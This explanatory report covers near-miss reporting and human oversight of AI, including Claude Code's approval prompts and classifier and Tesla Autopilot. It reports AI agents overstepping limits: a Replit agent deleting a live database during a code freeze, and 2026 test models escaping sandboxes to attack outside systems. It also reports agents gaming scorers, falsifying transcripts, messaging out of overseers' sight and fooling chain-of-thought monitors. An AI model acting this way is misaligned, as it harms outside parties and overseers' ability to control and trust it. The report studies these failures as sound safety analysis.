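A good safety culture may produce both more reports and fewer accidents, so a simple comparison between organisations with many reports and those with few would be misleading. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Madsen on two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety. If this also made the engineering worse, reports would fall as danger rose, even if nobody ever acted on a report.

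Comparing the same organisation before and after it starts a programme can also mislead. Suppose a factory averages four injuries a year, has eight in one bad year and introduces near-miss reporting in response. Even if the programme has no effect, the factory should expect about four injuries the following year, and managers could wrongly credit the programme with halving the number. The factory may also have bought safer machines after the bad year, which could reduce injuries whether or not the programme works.

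A controlled trial could avoid these problems, but it would have to be very large. If reporting reduced accidents by 20%, a trial with two groups of equal exposure would need about 350 accidents in the group without reporting and 280 in the group with it. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. A trial might be possible for minor injuries in warehouses, but not for airliner collisions or damage to reactor cores. The lack of proof in aviation and nuclear power is therefore weak evidence against reporting, and a reason to measure something more frequent than accidents, such as how often aircraft pass too close to each other.

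### Collecting faster than learning

Carl Macrae, who had studied airline safety investigators, argued in 2016 that hospitals collect incident reports faster than they learn from them. Investigators have to work out what a report means, find out whether the same problem exists elsewhere and persuade someone to fix it. This takes far longer than filing the report, so encouraging staff to report more can make the backlog worse.

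Macrae's book *Close Calls* describes how airline investigators investigate near misses. A review on an LSE blog highlights the rules of thumb they use to interpret brief departures from normal operations. The physician Robert Wears thought healthcare could learn from the book. According to The Hospitalist (2016), he argued that people who discuss aviation as a model for healthcare may miss the most important points.

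Near Reagan airport, only about 1 in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory reports concerned a close call between a helicopter and an airliner, so someone reading them in order could have gone through hundreds without finding one. After the collision, the FAA used an AI model to categorise reports and summarise common problems, including approaches to runway 33 and missed warnings from controllers. Large collections of reports are now much easier to search, but people still have to choose what to look for and act on what they find.

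Hospitals can also have more reports than they can investigate while most near misses go unreported. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% of the nurses surveyed correctly recognised a near miss, and 42% classed it as a hazard. Just over half said they rarely or never reported near misses to the hospital's system. A campaign to encourage reporting might capture more near misses, but it would not help if nobody had time to investigate existing reports.

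Some reports have led to real improvements. From the findings on Salem's breakers, other plants learned exactly what to test. The Davis-Besse crew of 1985 dealt with a stuck relief valve far faster than earlier crews had, which is unusually good evidence of a change in practice because the same fault recurred and investigators could time the crew's response. But the training behind that response followed an accident, after earlier memos about a near miss had changed nothing.

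Other successes are less certain. When an airport promises to repaint a confusing taxiway marking, the report has reached someone who can remove the hazard. Someone still has to check whether the airport repainted the marking and whether pilots stopped taking the wrong turn. These cases are evidence that reporting can be useful, but they don't refute Macrae's complaint that reports in hospitals seldom lead to action.

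### What a closed case requires

An organisation should close a near-miss case only when a named person or group has been responsible for it, something has changed, and someone has checked that the change altered what people do.

The owner of a near-miss report needs enough authority to make the change, or to demand a decision from someone who can. The memo before Three Mile Island went unanswered because nobody had to decide on it. In 2025 the Army began sending every near-miss report to the safety officer of the reporter's unit, who has to respond. That gives each report an owner, but a unit's safety officer cannot move a helicopter route. If the owner decides that no change is worthwhile, they should record the reason and what new evidence would reopen the case, so that others can tell a considered decision to accept the risk from neglect.

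The NTSB tracks whether others have acted on its recommendations. It closed its urgent recommendation to restrict Route 4 after the FAA went further than it asked. It kept open a second recommendation, to find an alternative route, because the FAA had promised the work but not finished it. This tracking is a good way to avoid counting a promise as a change, but a change may still not work once it is made.

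The final check should therefore measure practice. Near Reagan airport, the FAA could use the same radar data that revealed the danger. If very close passes still occurred at the old average of 2.2 a month, the chance of seeing none for three months would be about 0.15%. Three months without one would thus be strong evidence of improvement, provided there were still enough flights for such passes to occur. Three months without a collision would be almost no evidence, because the airport had gone much longer without one before January 2025.

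Checking documents would not have been enough. The height limit was on the chart, but half the helicopter flights through one section exceeded it. FAA rules required regular route reviews that did not happen, and the helicopter's transponder was switched on but did not broadcast its position. At the packing plant, moving the reset button would meet the first two requirements if someone were responsible for it. Managers would then have to watch a few restarts to see whether the crew looked into the cell before pressing the button.

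## How people use the safeguards of deployed AI

Many AI systems in everyday use rely on a person to approve, watch or check their actions, much as the packing plant relied on its crew to look into the cell. Software developers approve the commands of coding agents, drivers watch the road while a car steers itself, and lawyers check the citations an AI model supplies. The evidence on how well people do these jobs comes from company usage data, crash reports and court decisions.

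### Approving a coding agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or submitting web forms. Coding agents edit files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to deleting a database. Their best-known safeguard is the approval prompt, a request for a person's permission before the agent takes its next action.

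Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can read files without asking permission. Under its original default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it asked before every file change and shell command. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, or turn the prompts off. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

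Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode". In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to allow a dangerous action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

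Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users reject the agent's proposed plans much more often, 39% of the time.

Many users have also cut the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by 5 percentage points roughly every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. They allowed any shell command for 5% of users and were practically equivalent to that for another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

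People hand over more control as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes the increase to gradually growing trust, but adds that some users may be changing a default they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on the tool from the start.

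Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This can work well when the agent is writing the wrong code, because the user can discard it, but it is much less useful against a command that deletes something in a second.

### When the dangerous command comes

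A high approval rate does not show whether people would stop a dangerous command. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The company then ran its classifier on the same commands. The published figures give this breakdown:

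| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second layer of defence.

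Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But more breaks would not have solved the problem, because even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Perhaps they were already in the habit of clicking through prompts, or did not understand the commands.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless developers are, because the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not destroy their own work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier does better than the prompts it replaces. Still, the gap is so large that accounting for these possible biases is unlikely to reverse the result.

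Data from real sessions are weaker evidence. Anthropic used a model to grade harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work.

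In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

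The classifier could make the remaining prompts more informative. In the same test it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews everything will find one danger per 1,000 prompts, while about 1 in 6 of the classifier's blocks will be a real danger. That would reduce the false alarms that wore down the packing plant crew, but it would also give people less practice at reviewing.

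The classifier's blocks also provide a record of near misses. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to delete training jobs using hundreds of processors. It stopped another from posting an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed. Ordinary approval prompts could produce a similar record only if people refused the dangerous actions.

### A deleted database

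In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that on the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

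| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Instruction to freeze the code | Lemkin gave it, but nothing enforced it |
| Separate databases for development and live use | Replit did not yet set these up automatically, so the agent could reach live data while working on the app |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Replit offered it, but Lemkin apparently believed the agent's statement that it could not undo the deletion |

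The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. People can break such a rule too, but Lemkin could reasonably have assumed that the software would enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and work on a mode for planning without changing code. Separation is the stronger remedy because it protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

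Replit's rollback feature resembles the tablets in the Black Hawk near Washington, which could display the jet but did not work as a warning system in practice. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described the feature, including its coverage of database changes. But Lemkin was getting his recovery information from the same agent that had caused the damage.

Accounts of the outcome differ. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, refers to permanent data loss. But Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. Anyone who relied on the monitor's entry would not learn about the one safeguard that worked.

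### Watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. The car monitors whether the driver is engaged and warns them if they aren't. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles.

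NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 miles an hour travels about 500 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

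These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for engagement, so the monitoring system was accepting behaviour that did not amount to paying attention. NHTSA concluded that the monitoring was too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It also criticised how Autopilot responded when a driver adjusted the steering. Other makers' systems paused and then resumed, but Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which gave drivers who wanted to stay involved a reason not to touch the wheel.

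NHTSA's investigation covered crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers noticed a hazard and braked in time. The agency also could not establish a reliable crash rate, because Tesla did not learn of every crash.

### Did the recall work?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States, to update their software. The update made warnings larger on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and set stricter requirements near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose access to Autopilot for a week. The update also showed more clearly when automatic steering had switched off, but owners of recalled cars had to turn that feature on and could turn it off again.

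Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, in the same categories as the earlier crashes. In one set of preliminary tests, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began.

Twenty crashes are a good reason to investigate, but without data on how far the cars were driven, they don't prove that the update failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without Autopilot and with and without the update. It also asked for the number of warnings and suspensions, which would help show whether drivers had become more attentive, although a stricter system could give more warnings to equally attentive drivers.

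By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate is excellent, but it doesn't measure what drivers do. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. In March 2026 it moved a separate investigation of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to a more advanced stage, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

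### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. A carmaker must report a crash within five days of learning about it if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash had one of these results:

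- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. That definition excludes almost every near miss. If a driver looks up and brakes a foot short of a parked fire engine, the maker does not have to report it, although the event may reveal as much about the driver's attention as a collision would.

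The 2025 amendment also dropped some milder crashes from the reporting requirement. Carmakers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, a change Consumer Reports complained about in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it wanted to concentrate on the reports most useful in its safety reviews. It expects the yearly paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The change is a sensible way to find serious defects with limited staff, but it makes the record less useful for spotting a problem early.

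Carmakers cannot report crashes they do not know about. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes of Fords using the company's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Tesla receives more data from its cars, but mostly about crashes in which an air bag or similar device deployed. Air bags deployed in only 18% of the crashes reported to American police in 2021.

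NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker may report more crashes than its competitors because it has better data. The agency does not collect mileage under the order, so nobody can turn the crash counts into rates. Makers can also ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash confidential, which may hide what the driver was doing.

Some cars already record events that could reveal near misses, such as warnings, forced shutdowns of the system and sudden braking. NHTSA can ask for some of these data during an investigation, as it did with Tesla, but the order does not require makers to supply them routinely.

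### Checking citations

AI models sometimes invent court cases or attribute false quotations to real ones. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, so the safeguard is an instruction to look up each citation. When a lawyer skips this step and somebody notices, the court may write a decision about it.

The researcher Damien Charlotin collects these decisions in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports a total of about 712 in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year. The total had reached 1,398 by early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October.

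The problem became much more visible in 2026. The database grew by roughly five decisions a day both before and after May, compared with an average of fewer than two a day in 2025. Some additions are older decisions, so this rate is only a rough guide to how many decisions courts are now writing.

In October, the legal software company Vaquill (2026) analysed the database's 1,492 American entries. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About four in five entries did not identify the AI tool, so the database is a poor guide to which tools are least reliable. In *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee (2026) counted 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases by September.

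Many of these events are near misses in the sense that someone spotted the false citation before a court relied on it. Other false citations made it into decisions. In April 2026, for example, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts a New York trademark case in which a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. Fourteen of the 60 cases the brief cited did not exist. The lawyer filed more false citations after the court raised the problem, and in February 2026 the judge entered judgment against the client. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

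The three reviews may not have provided defence in depth, because they may all have shared the same weakness. One search for each case in a legal database would have been a more independent check. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar point in November 2026, when it barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. Even a cursory search of the court's database would have revealed some of the errors, according to UA.News' *The ECHR suspended a Romanian lawyer for two years* (2026).

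An analysis of 114 American cases involving false citations by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, found that they overwhelmingly involved lawyers working alone or in small firms. These lawyers may have less time to check their work, or nobody else to check it. Large firms may also catch more false citations before filing, in which case the safeguard worked but left no court record.

### Failed safeguard or justified trust?

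A person who approves almost everything may have stopped working as a safeguard, or may be sensibly saving their attention for when it matters because the system is usually right.

It is hard to tell from the approval rate whether people review commands carefully or approve them without reading. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refuses only those will approve 99.9%, and someone who never reads a prompt will approve 100%. The actual figure of 97% is lower than both, presumably because people refuse many harmless commands that they don't want.

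The case for justified trust is strongest for coding agents, because most commands are harmless and developers can undo many mistakes. Reading 10,000 prompts at five seconds each takes almost 14 hours. If 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous and the reader stops 13.6% of those, preventing one takes about 100 hours of reading, and few people would choose to do that. Users also reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they pay attention when their judgement is more useful.

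People should trust an AI agent less when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who does this well. He uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's work himself when it affects other teams. However, a company is likely to choose an example that reflects well on its product. The settings data are less encouraging, because a rule that allows practically any shell command allows disastrous commands as well as routine ones.

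A developer can be right to think that the next command is safe, and the approval prompt can still be nearly useless against the rare command that isn't. The experiment with planted commands supports both points. Companies should therefore not count routine approval as strong protection, even if developers are behaving reasonably when they approve commands.

Trust is harder to justify in legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but looking up a case takes only a few minutes, and a client can lose the lawsuit because of a false one.

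The most useful evidence would be how often people stop harmful actions. For coding agents, companies could repeat the planted-command experiment with consenting developers working on their own projects, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous commands. They could also record how long developers look at each approval prompt and whether they spend longer on riskier ones. If developers stopped most of the planted commands while approving nearly everything else, their trust would look justified.

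The number of hazards that drivers handled in time is missing. Suppose that drivers on Autopilot failed to respond to 59 clearly visible hazards. Their supervision would be terrible if they had met 100 such hazards, but very good if they had met a million. Carmakers could estimate the total number of hazards from a sample of recordings in which a driver took over or braked hard.

Legal citations would be the easiest to study, because anyone with access to a case database can check them. Courts could take a random sample of filings each year and look up every citation. That would give the first reliable rate of invented citations, including those that nobody noticed. To learn how often lawyers' own checks catch them, researchers would also need drafts from before the checks, which firms could supply in confidence.

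## AI testing incidents of 2026: what was assumed and what happened

Before releasing an AI model, companies test how well it can attack computer systems, to learn what protection it will need. They switch off some of its usual safeguards for these tests, because those would hide what it can do. Preventing harm then depends mainly on a sandbox meant to seal the test off from other systems, and on the model's own restraint. In several tests in 2026 neither was enough, and models reached outside systems they had no permission to use.

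### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs (each run is one attempt by a model at a task). The company found three incidents across six runs.

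In each test, the model had to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environment. Its machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew about the connection.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but Anthropic counted every run in which the model might have been able to reach the internet. The rate may have been much higher among the runs in which it actually could.

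The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called it troubling that nobody had detected it for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic discovered the incidents only because another company had one, much as Salem's staff discovered their first breaker failure only because of a second.

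Anthropic listed several precautions that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. The prompt also contributed to the problem. It stated that there was no internet access, but it did not include an instruction against using the internet or a limit on where the model could search. Because the model did have access, the false statement made real systems look like part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write such boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet").

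In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. All four did some harm:

| Model | How it treated signs that its target was real | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Copied user data and, in one run, deleted an account | Lost access to the target in the run studied most closely |
| Mythos 5 | Wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that the internet was simulated | Its harmful software ran on 15 outside systems, and it entered a security firm's database | Ran out of time |
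| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy | Broke into one outside system and downloaded files | Recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Almost always treated outside machines as part of the exercise | Took passwords, changed settings and read one person's private information | Used up its budget |

### OpenAI's sandbox

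Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open, but at OpenAI the isolation failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited flaws in a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and into some of OpenAI's research systems.

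OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the unofficial message board and others reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 4 July heavy agent activity crashed the shared service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked one route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The incident's leaders did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security alerts picked up suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

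The events in May resemble the one at Davis-Besse in 1977. In both cases, somebody had seen the important part, but the people who could stop the next accident did not have that information. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. One improvement is that, for the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

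OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring the tests would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is for the August version of the monitoring system, after the company had studied the incident, so the early July version might have done worse.

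Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic's January incident began in a similar way, when the model accidentally put its own target out of reach. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work because staff had set it up wrongly. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

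### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Some that read the messages refused to help.

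The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored so they could pass tasks they could not solve. Many already had the correct answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI had not built that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. The bigger limitation is that METR did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned remedies. Its findings are therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of why the warning in May went no further.

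METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. It stands by its conclusions. An accident investigator with legal powers, such as the NTSB, does not depend on companies' invitations.

METR agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents as well. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's first major report from Anthropic, in November, was about how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. It is separate from the inquiry into the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

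### Searching and re-running old tests

AI companies have one advantage over airlines and nuclear plants in that a test leaves a transcript of the instructions given to the model, its written reasoning, every action it took and every reply it received. Staff can search these transcripts months later for events that nobody noticed at the time.

Anthropic's July review overlooked a set of transcripts, and the company found the January incident only while collecting records for METR. In September Anthropic published the results of a much larger search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

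Finding all four incidents is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5^4). The designers of the actual search also knew beforehand what those four looked like.

Researchers can also use transcripts to replay part of an episode. They cut the transcript just before an important action, change one detail and let the model continue, many times. If later steps need replies from outside systems, another AI model makes them up. If the model stops more often after the change, the detail probably mattered. Investigators of the near miss over Yaizu could not run this test on the 747's captain, because they could not return him to the same moment with the same memories and a different instruction from the controller.

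These are some of Anthropic's results:

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | Acknowledged that it might be real far more often (88%, up from about 11%), but went outside the sandbox about as often as before (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Stated plainly that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs |
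| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of re-runs if the reminder came immediately before, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Acted against the company in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the company in 23% of re-runs, mostly just reading pages or data |
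| Internal research model | Told it that it could end a broken task without penalty | Gave up within four turns of losing its target in every re-run |

These differences affect which safeguards would work. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that would not have stopped it, but a clear notice about permission usually would have. For the research model, a working way to give up might have been enough. Mythos 5 is more worrying because it mostly continued even when it acknowledged that the internet might be real. The effect of reminders also faded quickly, so a rule given at the start of a run lasting many hours may offer little protection by the end.

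Re-runs begin partway through an episode, so the model may simply continue what it was already doing. The invented replies are imperfect, and Anthropic relied on other AI models to grade the results because there were too many for people to check. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the exact percentages.

The transcripts may also be incomplete or wrong. A model does not always write down everything that influences its actions. METR found that agents at OpenAI had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they thought the scorer would read them. Investigators who rely on transcripts will need an independent record, such as network logs, to check them against.

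### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and *alignment* is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company argued that its models had believed, arguably reasonably, that everything they encountered was simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

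By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September, after the re-runs, the company called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they had written.

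One experiment supports the revision especially well. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the replies it had received, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it rarely did so while focused on its task.

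Another result undermined the encouraging finding from July. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the research model had stopped, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of re-runs. It might have stopped later in others, but Anthropic had treated what may have been luck as a sign of good judgement, as people often do after a near miss.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes a properly sealed sandbox would have prevented all four incidents, however the models reasoned. But an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests that fixing the sandbox would not be enough. The institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions during a security test. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a forgotten connection cannot have been the cause.

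Biased reasoning can also weaken a second safeguard. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the old transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning is not a complete remedy, however. The auto mode classifier, which does not receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's actions looked like an ordinary security exercise.

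### What staff did

Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but this work had not covered tests of models, especially those that outside firms ran. Staff watched some high-risk tests live, but for most they had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

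Staff decisions also shaped how the models behaved. Anthropic trains models on many practice tasks, called training environments, some of which accidentally reward cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments for a person to judge. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Reviewers still dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, much as operators dismiss alarms they have learned to distrust, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

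Anthropic did not report how many flags were correct, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewers were careless or overwhelmed. It also has not proved that flawed environments caused the incidents. However, it trained an experimental model on 80 such environments, and in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident that model attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of Anthropic's released models did so. This makes the connection plausible, although flawed environments made up a far larger share of the experimental model's training than of any real model's.

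A second decision was which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained one on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. The choice was understandable given what staff knew, and it shows how hard it is to separate the model's faults from those of the people who made it.

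### A false tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic then widened its search to less serious events in ordinary tests, including tests that allowed models to use the internet, and published the results on 9 October. In most cases, a model that could not complete a task had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026).

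The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. It filled in and submitted the form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

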